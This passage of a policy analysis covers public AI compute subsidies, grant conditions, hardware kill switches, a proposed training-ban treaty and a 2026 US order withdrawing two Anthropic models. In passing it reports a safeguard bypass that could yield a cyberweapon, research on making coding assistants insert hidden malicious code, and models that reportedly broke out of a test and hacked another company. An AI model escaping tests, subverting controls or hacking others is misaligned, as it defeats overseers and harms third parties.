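The call for applications usually determines which aim takes priority. NAIRR's first call, in early 2024, invited projects on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", according to MeriTalk's *NSF, DoE Award 35 Projects First Round Access to NAIRR Pilot*. That call was an example of allocation in Sastry and colleagues' sense. Starting in May 2024, a longer call, which Granted AI reproduces, accepted "meritorious proposals" from American researchers, educators and some small companies.

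### How wide the compute gap is

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and identified the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers built 81% in 2022. In a separate sample of 2,333 papers from a leading 2021 conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams'.

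The gap between industry and academia has since become nearly total for notable models. According to Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90% of these models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia.

Two surveys found that many researchers lack compute. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 229 people who work on language technology reported how many chips they could use. Fifteen of them had 86% of the total, and 57% of participants said that a lack of compute had stopped them from running experiments. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The second survey is small, and the team recruited partly by word of mouth,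 so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

An engineer who knows the right software techniques can also relieve a shortage of compute, by more than doubling what a laboratory gets from its existing chips. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on four A100 chips would take 41 days with standard settings. The best combination of known techniques would cut that to 18 days, which is within reach of the better-equipped academics.

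University-scale hardware is improving, but slowly by industry's standards. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from three language-technology conferences, including some by company researchers. Among the papers that gave enough detail, the median computing speed rose about 14-fold between 2020 and 2025, or 1.7-fold a year. The compute used to train the largest language models grew roughly fivefold a year. A public programme that aims to close this gap will fail, but it has a much better chance if it aims to let academics study large models without building them.

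### What extra compute produces

The best evidence comes from XSEDE, a network of American supercomputers that served all the sciences. A committee judged how much compute each project needed. Demand always exceeded supply, so XSEDE used a formula each quarter to cut the recommended amounts. Two projects with the same assessed need could therefore receive different amounts if one applied in a busier quarter. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, used this near-random variation to study 711 projects.

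Boudou and McKeon found that 10% more compute led to 15% more papers. Researchers with more compute also moved to newer and less popular topics. Their papers received fewer citations but appeared in equally good journals, which Boudou and McKeon take as a sign of smaller audiences rather than weaker work. If output rises faster than compute, XSEDE would have got more papers by funding fewer projects in full. But the study compares funded projects with one another, so it can't show what applicants would have done without a grant, and it doesn't examine AI research separately.

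An older episode does allow a comparison with universities that had no computer. Between 1951 and 1969, 184 American research universities opened their first computing centres, often years apart. In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) measured the gap between subjects that had relied on hand calculation and other subjects at universities with a computer. They then subtracted the same gap at universities still waiting for one. Within ten years, the calculation-heavy parts of physical science produced about 15% more papers than the others, and those papers drew about 22% more citations.

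The gains were largest where scientists already knew what to calculate and lacked only the means. This suggests that those who award compute today could ask whether an applicant lacks chips or ideas. The percentages don't carry over, though, because the first computers were a far bigger change than a few thousand extra chip-hours.

Wang, Huynh and Tang (2026), in *Powering Innovation*, compared changes over time at universities with and without high-performance computing platforms. Universities with platforms became more efficient at innovation, by amounts that varied with region, ranking and type. The platforms may not explain all of this gain, because universities that were already improving may have been more likely to get them.

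Other studies only measure correlation. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most compute accounted for 84% to 90% of all compute but only 27% to 32% of citations. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, also found that papers with more compute tended to attract more citations. Strong teams may attract both more compute and more citations, so neither result shows that compute causes the higher citation counts.

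There is little evidence even of this quality about NAIRR. NSF's two-year account describes selected projects, including models that identify farm pests and help plan treatment for cervical cancer. NSF's *Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025) proposed interviews, document review and descriptive statistics, all limited to one topic, and mentioned no comparison group. Such a study can show what the funded teams did, but not whether they would have done it without NAIRR.

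Britain could better measure the effects of its compute grants at almost no cost, because it already picks some winners of its large compute call by lottery. Applicants who lose the draw are as good on average as those who win, so any later difference between the two groups is due to the grant or to chance.

### How much goes to safety

NSF's account does not break down NAIRR's compute by purpose. The 35 projects from the safety call make up about 4% of the roughly 900 teams and educators the pilot reached, but some of the others also work on safety, including two of the five projects that NSF highlights. One tested whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, and the other will let researchers examine the internal workings of large models. Because NSF chose which projects to highlight, these five are weak evidence of how common safety work is among the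 rest.

The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* describes the first-round projects as covering diverse subjects, including language-model safety, but these subject labels don't show whether subsidised access steers AI development.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* provides the closest thing to a baseline, though it covers NSF's grants of money, not compute. It took a random sample of 500 grants from NSF's computing directorate for 2018 to 2022 and classified them by hand from their abstracts. It estimates that 10% to 15% of AI funding went to "trustworthy AI", defined as work on robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy. Robustness, which includes safety, received about 6% and interpretability about 2%. The total showed no clear trend, although officials talked about trustworthy AI increasingly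 often during those years.

These figures are rough. Many of the 500 grants did not concern AI, so the estimate for interpretability is probably based on fewer than ten grants. A compute programme could still apply the method to its own project list in a few weeks.

Besiroglu and colleagues would give priority for public compute to research that industry is likely to neglect. They list scrutiny of large models, safety and security, open models for problems with no paying market, and risky interdisciplinary ideas. A programme could reserve a fixed share for scrutiny and for safety and security, as some programmes already do for industrial users.

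### Conditions on grants

A government can attach conditions to the compute it subsidises. In the 1950s and 1960s, NSF helped pay for university computers on condition that the whole campus could use them. Aldighieri and Malpassi report that this reinforced a model of shared computing centres, which housed more than half of the machines in their data. Universities had reason to accept the condition because a UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million, about $15 million today, and few could pay for one alone.

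Today's programmes mostly ask users for a final report and proof of identity. Sastry and colleagues warn that, in other sciences, badly supervised grants to nonprofits have paid for needlessly risky research. They want subsidised users to face the same oversight as everyone else. Conditions could become stricter as grants get larger.

| Condition | Which grants | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Report of compute used and its purpose | All | The operator's own logs |
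| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Those above 83,000 chip-hours, enough for a small general-purpose model, and any that train biological models | Testers from outside the team |
| Protection of the model's weights | The same | A security review before the team receives its main allocation |
| Publication of results and code | Research grants, with an exception for dangerous details | A search one year after the grant ends |

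Published papers report compute use too poorly to replace logs. Hao and colleagues found that only about 17% of papers on large, general-purpose models gave the number of chips. They also compared 140 papers with the first authors' accounts, and in 46% of cases the authors had used more chips than the paper stated. Some had not counted experiments that were dropped from the final version.

Sastry and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring open release for subsidised technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Such a rule needs some judgement, because a tool that finds software flaws may help both, and somebody has to decide which it helps more before the code is public.

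Conditions on subsidised compute don't bind a company that doesn't want the grant. If Britain gave OpenAI the whole of Isambard-AI, the company's compute would grow by only 0.3%, and it would not accept an unwelcome safety test in return. The conditions do have force over university teams and start-ups like Sarvam. A compute reserve could impose terms on the largest developers because it would be their main source of new chips, but its power would then come from controlling the market rather than from subsidising access.

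Subsidised researchers can still affect the large developers indirectly, by finding faults in their models and building tests that regulators adopt. This work requires access to the models as well as chips. Hao and colleagues found that researchers most often used Llama, whose weights Meta published. Owners of closed models can refuse access to the internals, however many chip-hours a researcher has. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend structured access, which lets outsiders examine a model without receiving a copy. A government would have to negotiate this access with the developers or require it by law.

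### Objections

Public spending is tiny beside private spending, which rules out any plan to match the leading developers or set the pace of the field. It matters much less for work that needs modest amounts of compute. A tenth of Isambard-AI's annual capacity is about 4.8 million chip-hours, enough to give more than 130 researchers four chips each all year. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey has four chips for only a few days at a time. In Chen and colleagues' data, most highly cited papers came from outside the best-equipped fifth.

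A more troubling objection is that subsidies may speed up dangerous work. Better methods for making models reliable also make them more useful, so safety grants can advance capabilities, and grants for start-ups are usually meant to. Boudou and McKeon's results add to the concern, because if extra compute draws researchers towards new and little-studied topics, reviewers will know least about the risks of that work. These programmes probably have little effect on overall progress, since they supply so little of the world's compute. But a single project on pathogens can still pose a substantial risk, which only screening before the award addresses.

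Officials may also be bad at choosing. Many economists prefer cash to benefits in kind, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the debate. A laboratory given cash could hire an engineer instead of renting chips, and Khandelwal and colleagues' tests suggest the engineer might be the better purchase. With compute, however, the operator can see how much each team uses and can stop a project that breaks the rules. To learn whether its users value compute or cash more, a programme could offer a few of them, picked at random, a choice between chip-hours and the same value in money.

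Letting expert reviewers choose who gets access also creates a bias, towards research-intensive universities. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up 71% of users of NSF's shared computing resources and took about three-quarters of the computing time. Some of this is to be expected, because those universities employ many of the people who need supercomputers. But they also have staff who help write proposals, and each grant makes the next one easier to win. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for NSF, recommends standing governance and advisory groups to plan such resources. Giving smaller universities seats on these groups would help reduce the bias, as would choosing among good proposals by lottery.

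Finally, much of the money goes to the companies that already dominate. The ten chip types that appear most often in Hao and colleagues' papers all come from Nvidia. The sums are small for these firms, since all the chips in India's programme would be less than 0.3% of the world's total even if each were as fast as an H100. The habits that users form on one supplier's systems matter more. Britain's AMD machine in Cambridge and India's mix of suppliers help to weaken those habits.

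### How an auditor could judge a programme

An auditor needs measures that a programme can't improve simply by spending more.

| Measure | How to get it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Research that would not otherwise have happened | Compare winners and losers of a lottery after two or three years | The losers did the same work with other compute |
| Share of chip-hours for safety and other neglected work | Two people separately classify a random sample of projects | The share falls as the programme grows |
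| Spread among users | Share of computing time that goes to the ten largest recipients | It rises every year |
| Practical effect | Count the faults that developers fixed and the tests that regulators adopted | Many papers and no users |
| Compliance | Compare a sample of final reports with the operator's logs | Large differences that nobody had noticed |
| Dependence on suppliers | Share of spending that goes to each chip and cloud company | One company could halt the programme |

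Suppose 60 of 100 lottery winners finish the study they proposed, and 45 of 100 losers finish theirs with compute from elsewhere. The programme then accounts for about 15 of the winners' 60 completed studies. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from 1 to 29 percentage points, so the auditor would have to combine results from several rounds before drawing a firm conclusion.

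Samples of projects have a similar limit. If 10% of 100 sampled projects concern safety, the true share is probably between 4% and 16%. A sample of 400 narrows this to between 7% and 13%. The auditor should also weight projects by chip-hours, because fifty small safety grants can use less compute than one company's language model.

Citations are a poor measure for this purpose. When XSEDE's users had more compute, they published more and explored newer subjects, but their citations fell. Ranking programmes by citations would penalise those that support exploratory work, which is one of the things Besiroglu and colleagues want public compute to support.

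## Enforcing a prohibition on dangerous development

Conditions on subsidised compute bind only the developers that take the subsidy. To stop a developer that can pay for its own compute, a government has to forbid the training run and be able to halt it. No current law that uses a compute threshold does this. These laws require developers above the threshold to notify officials, test their models or publish safety information, but they allow training to continue. A prohibition would need a new law and a procedure that officials can complete before the training run ends.

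### From suspicion to a halt

Suppose a law forbids unlicensed training above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Marlow Systems, the invented company whose rented chips set off its provider's alert on day 56, has no licence. At 34% utilisation, Marlow would exceed that limit around day 112. The table shows which powers an official could use today at each step.

| Step | Power that exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
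|---|---|---|
| Define the forbidden act | EU, California and New York: duties that begin at a compute threshold | A ban on training above one |
| Gather evidence | EU: the Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | Providers' reports on all large customers, and a right to inspect a run under way |
| Give notice | US: the Commerce Department can write to a company that it needs an export licence | A notice that sets out the evidence and allows time to reply |
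| Order a stop | EU: the Commission can restrict a model's sale | An order to halt training |
| Cut off compute | US: the Commerce Department can refuse licences for chips that would serve companies from listed countries | An order to suspend any customer that breaks a safety rule |
| Punish | EU: fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. California: up to $1 million per violation | Penalties for the illegal run itself |
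| Allow appeal | EU and US: companies can go to court | A hearing within days, while the chips stand idle |

The law should forbid starting or continuing a training run that the developer expects to exceed the threshold. If the offence began only at 10²⁶ FLOP, officials who knew Marlow's plans would have to wait until it had finished the model they wanted to prevent. A ban on models with dangerous abilities has the same problem, because nobody can test an ability before the model has it. Sastry and colleagues would reserve preventive controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate. For lesser harms, governments can rely on fines and lawsuits after the event.

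The provider's report reaches the regulator on day 59, and two days later the regulator asks Marlow what it is using the chips for. Marlow says 40% of them serve users. Inspectors can't verify this from billing records, so they need to see the training logs. In Britain they would need Marlow's consent, because the AI Security Institute evaluates models by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to demand access, as Ansari notes.

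If Marlow has 14 days to answer, inspectors take a week, and Marlow gets five more days to respond to a draft order, the order comes on day 87. By then Marlow has used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if utilisation is 34%, which is still under the limit, but 1.2 × 10²⁶ if it is 60%, in which case the model already exists. The regulator therefore also needs the power to pause a run for a few days as soon as the records conflict. Marlow would save a checkpoint and lose little work, but 48,000 idle H100s cost about $1 million a day at $0.85 an hour each. If the government had to repay Marlow after a false alarm, it would have a reason to use the power carefully.

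After losing access to the chips, Marlow still has the partly trained model. Marlow could copy the checkpoint file to a provider in another country and resume training there. A stop order should therefore forbid any transfer of the weights, put the existing copies under seal and warn other providers.

The penalties in current law would not deter a determined company. If Marlow hoped to gain $500 million from a prohibited training run and had a 60% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed about $830 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. For a start-up with few sales, even the EU's maximum fine is only €15 million. A law could also impose prison terms on managers who knowingly broke the ban and require the company to delete the model. Deletion is irreversible, so it should wait until the appeals are over.

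Drafters could start from the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) for the order and the appeal. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down. The company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, and the government would check compliance by audit or on-site inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. No reply would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

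These deadlines suit an emergency, but the court has no deadline, so a wrongly accused company could stay shut for months. The bill also wouldn't apply to Marlow. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model they offer to others, and it takes effect only after an incident, such as unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. Incidents during structured testing don't count. It is unclear whether that exception would cover the OpenAI models that broke out of a test in July and hacked another company.

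### Ways to stop a run

Officials can enforce a prohibition by acting on the developer, its compute provider, or the chips. Ansari rated how close most of these methods are to use.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the developer | Usable wherever the law allows it | The developer has to obey | Officials single out a company |
| Suspension by the compute provider | Usable now | Developers with their own chips, or a provider abroad | Honest customers lose service after a false alarm |
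| Refusing export licences for chips | Usable now | Chips already delivered keep working | Buyers turn to other suppliers |
| Operating licence on the chip, which a regulator can decline to renew | Needs research and development | Existing chips don't have it | A hacker or hostile government disables legitimate computing |
| Limits on networking between chips | Speculative on the chip; limits on cluster size from outside it need only engineering | Training methods that need less communication | Slows scientific computing |
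| Keys held by several parties | Speculative | No prototype exists | One party blocks everyone |

Suspension by a provider is the most practical way to stop Marlow. Providers already close the accounts of customers who break their terms. Sastry and colleagues suggest that providers also use their control over access to impose conditions, such as requiring a developer to submit an audit before it gets a large amount of compute. They want the regulator to set these conditions, because a provider earns more by approving more customers. If a developer owns its chips, the official can only order it to stop and, if it ignores the order, turn to the police or the power company.

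Hardware controls stay with the chip wherever it goes and would work even if its owner refused to cooperate. They could also replace some blunter measures. For example, a government that could stop a chip from joining a large cluster might let more countries buy it. But Sastry and colleagues call these ideas highly speculative, and Ansari's estimate of development times implies that chips with such controls would not be widespread until the 2030s.

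The best-developed proposal is a licence that expires. A small processor on the chip holds a signed digital certificate, which a regulator renews periodically. Without a renewal, the chip slows down or stops. Ansari compares one version to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that switches on processor features for customers who pay.

A regulator that stops development by refusing to renew chip licences can do so sooner if the licences are short. If Marlow's licences ran for 30 days and the regulator refused to renew them just after issuing a batch, 48,000 chips could still perform 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the licences expired. With seven-day licences, the figure is about 10²⁵. But with short licences, a fault in the licensing system would soon disable chips at hospitals and banks that had done nothing wrong. Petrie's security blocks would license an amount of computation instead of a period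 of time.

Slowing chips may also be too weak. In a scheme Ansari describes, chips without a valid licence drop to 1% of their performance. Marlow's 48,000 chips would then match 480 running at full speed, which could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 72 days.

**Networking limits** would hinder the training of large models, which requires chips to exchange results constantly. Each chip could communicate at full speed with a fixed group of others and only slowly with the rest. One proposal limits communication outside the group to 1 gigabyte per second. If a group shared a single link of that speed, sending a full set of 16-bit updates for a model with 500 billion parameters would take about 17 minutes. That would ruin a training run that exchanges updates every few seconds, but matter little to one that exchanges them every few hours.

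Developers are learning to train models across distant sites. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would stop the largest training runs without restricting other heavy computing. Gamers would not be affected, since they don't link large numbers of chips.

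The most ambitious idea is to have chips begin a large job only after several parties, such as a regulator, an auditor and an international body, have all signed it cryptographically. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open. The parties would have to know enough about a job to judge it, which means showing them trade secrets. Nobody has yet worked out who the parties would be, or what happens when one of them doesn't respond.

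### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government order to an AI company can take effect within hours. On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to block its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic can't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Rozenshtein knows of no earlier case in which a government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

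The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. The company said it had seen a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It had no chance to argue this before the order took effect.

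The legal basis was weak as well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. The rule the department cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly every foreigner in the world. It is also doubtful that answering a question over the internet counts as an export, because the user never receives the model's weights or code, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

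The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could distil its own model from the answers, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. But export rules on foreign nationals inside the United States exempt finished, machine-readable software, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and thought the legal framework at least plausible, since some of a model's answers might be controlled technology.

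The start-up Legion LegalTech sued within two weeks. Lawfare described the case as the first day in court for the government's "kill switch". The court had not ruled by 30 June, when the department lifted the restrictions after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It reportedly received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need permission in practice, although the president's June order on AI disclaimed any licensing requirement. The legal site Just Security points out that mandatory licensing would need authority from an existing or new statute.

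All of this concerned finished models. Anthropic kept its weights and chips, and the directive, as the company described it, would not have stopped it from training a more capable successor. The same order would achieve nothing against Marlow, because its model has no users to cut off.

### The Senate draft

In September, senators began negotiating a law that would give the government a clearer power to block the release of models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Stan reports that companies could challenge these decisions in federal court, and that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

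The negotiators published no text and had not settled how far the power would extend or who would run the safety tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

A right to go to court and a stated duty would both improve on the June letter. But this power, too, begins at release. A developer could finish a dangerous model, use it internally for a year and have it stolen without ever asking to release it. A government would need to act during training to prevent such a model from existing, and the draft as reported doesn't provide for that.

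The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. This would slow the growth of everyone's compute, but owners of existing clusters could still train any model they liked.

### A proposed international ban

The most detailed plan for a ban on training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than people, built with anything like current methods, would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The chip counts and costs below assume 90 days on H100s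 at 34% utilisation and Heim and Koessler's prices.

| Training run | Rule | H100s needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 4 | Up to $7,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 4 to 380 | $7,000 to $700,000 |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | More than 380 | More than $700,000 |

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 34% utilisation they would take three weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and almost six years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of a small cluster could do little harm unobserved. Intelligence agencies and police would help find existing chips, and inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to them.

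People could keep using existing models. The treaty would remain in force until researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, which could take decades. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions, and if those failed, other members could take stronger measures to disrupt the prohibited project.

The limits are far stricter than any in current law. The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which is less compute than DeepSeek used to train R1. Even a training run that used all of the smallest British compute grant, 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, would need approval.

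Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting a limit too high is much worse than setting it too low. Training methods will also have improved by the time a treaty takes effect, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP then will be more capable than one trained with that amount today. They also want to stop development before a catastrophic model exists, because afterwards governments would have to police every computer that could run it.

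The strength of this argument depends mostly on the size of the danger. In a 2023 survey that the proposal cites, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is a good reason to prepare such a treaty, but it doesn't establish that 10²⁴ FLOP is the right threshold, and someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably reject the treaty as too burdensome.

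### Objections to the ban

**Countries that don't sign** could continue the prohibited development. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They expect the two powers to get nearly every other country to join through pressure, sanctions and access to computing for permitted uses. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes a similar bargain, in which members get technical support and outsiders can't buy advanced chips.

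The low threshold makes the prohibition much harder to enforce. A forbidden run needs about 380 H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have brought the equivalent of hundreds of thousands into China. The servers for 380 H100s draw about half a megawatt, which is half the minimum size for inclusion in the planned American survey of data centres. Even if export controls keep a hostile state from building a giant cluster, it can still collect a few hundred chips.

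Members could also leave the treaty, which lets existing chips keep running. A government that seized a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three and a half days if it could use them all efficiently. Scher and colleagues accept that this leaves others little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the chip factories would lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues doubt that governments would agree to it.

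Better algorithms would undermine the limit even if everyone obeyed it. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, then in three years an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could take 80 days to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could lower the limit to compensate, but after five years the limit would have to be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which two H100s could exceed in 90 days.

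Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven on its own.

Scher and colleagues want to ban research that would lead to more capable general models, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview them and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. This looks like the weakest part of the plan, because people can develop new ideas without a data centre, and AI agents now do some of the work that would otherwise need more researchers. If a small group directed many agents, governments would have fewer people to interview.

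The treaty would also prevent some benefits. It exempts narrow systems such as those for self-driving cars, and AlphaFold 2 would not have broken the limit. But a new general model that was better at medicine or science would be illegal, however carefully its developer had built it. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, along with harm to financial markets and the end of America's technological lead, to avoid a worse one.

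Inspection would be intrusive, even for ordinary research. A university department with three standard servers of eight H100s each would have to move at least one to a monitored facility, and armed forces would have to show rivals what their chips were doing. Scher and colleagues hope that controls built into chips will reduce the number of visits. For now, proofs that reveal only whether a run obeyed the rules are not ready for a treaty between rivals, so verification would depend on inspectors with access to the machines.

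### Who controls the switch

A government with the power to stop dangerous training runs could also use it to stop a harmless run by a company it dislikes. The events of June made this a practical concern. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic for months, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth celebrated the order against the company. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that outsiders could not tell whether the motive was safety or a wish to crush the company.

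The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, describes how such a power could affect an election. A government could secretly give its own party early access to a new model and deny it to the opposing party. It could also hold back one company's release while approving a release by a competitor in which the president had invested.

Companies could also misuse the power by lobbying for rules that shut out their rivals. A switch on the chip gives hackers a target. Sastry and colleagues add that an AI system acting against its operators' wishes might learn to use the switch too.

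Scher and colleagues reply that doing nothing concentrates power even more. If a company built an AI far beyond human ability and could control it, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in the world. This is a fair answer for someone who expects such AI soon, but it is less persuasive to anyone who doubts it will come soon, because governments that already have armies and police would gain the power to switch off compute on the day the treaty took effect.

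Several safeguards could limit the danger, and the June case offers a test for each of them.

Courts can overturn an unjustified order, and judges have shown some willingness to rule against the government. One federal judge found that an official action against an AI company in 2026 was probably illegal retaliation for its speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. But Anthropic's models were available again before any court had ruled on the June order. Courts protect a company only if they have to hear the case within days, can see the secret evidence and have their own technical advisers. Even then, judges tend to defer to officials on national security.

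A narrow scope would have prevented the June order, because a power limited to training runs above a set size could not have been used to recall a chatbot. Sastry and colleagues want regulation to exclude consumer devices and small-scale computing. In 2022, fewer than one in 400,000 chips made were AI chips for data centres, so a law limited to those chips would affect almost nobody's computer. But a ban has to widen as algorithms improve. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²² FLOP and adding a limit of 16 chips would extend a rule from a few companies to thousands of laboratories.

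**Shared control** takes the decision away from any single official. How well it works depends on the voting rule. Suppose five parties hold keys, and each independently rejects 10% of safe runs and approves 20% of dangerous ones.

| Rule | Safe runs blocked | Dangerous runs approved |
|---|---|---|
| All five must sign | 41% | 0.03% |
| Any three must sign | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Requiring key holders to approve a run unanimously stops nearly every dangerous run, but lets any one party withhold approval to extract concessions from the rest. A majority rule prevents a single party from blocking a rival, but more dangerous runs are approved by mistake. Neither rule helps much if the key holders aren't independent. A second signature from another department would hardly have changed the June order, because the same president could have dismissed whoever refused to sign. An auditor with a fixed term,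 or a body that answers to the legislature, would be a better second signatory. The governing council in Scher and colleagues' treaty would begin with only the United States and China, so every other country would depend on two rivals agreeing.

**Expiry dates** require a government to justify its restrictions again. A stop order could lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. In June that would have saved Anthropic only about four days, but the department would also have had to put its evidence before a judge. Marlow's half-trained model would be no safer on day 15, so the judge must be able to renew the order as often as the evidence requires. The prohibition itself should last longer, perhaps five years, because a deadlocked parliament could let a shorter one lapse by accident. Sastry and colleagues suggest reviewing the thresholds and the list of controlled technologies at least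 once a year.

The Center for American Progress also wants officials to disclose their restrictions and Congress to be able to override them. Disclosure would have helped most in June, when the department's letter stayed secret for four days until Bloomberg published it. The government has also kept its later framework for testing models secret. If the law had required a published test that any model could fail, the department would have had to run it on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 too, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws, and either both models or neither would have come off the market.
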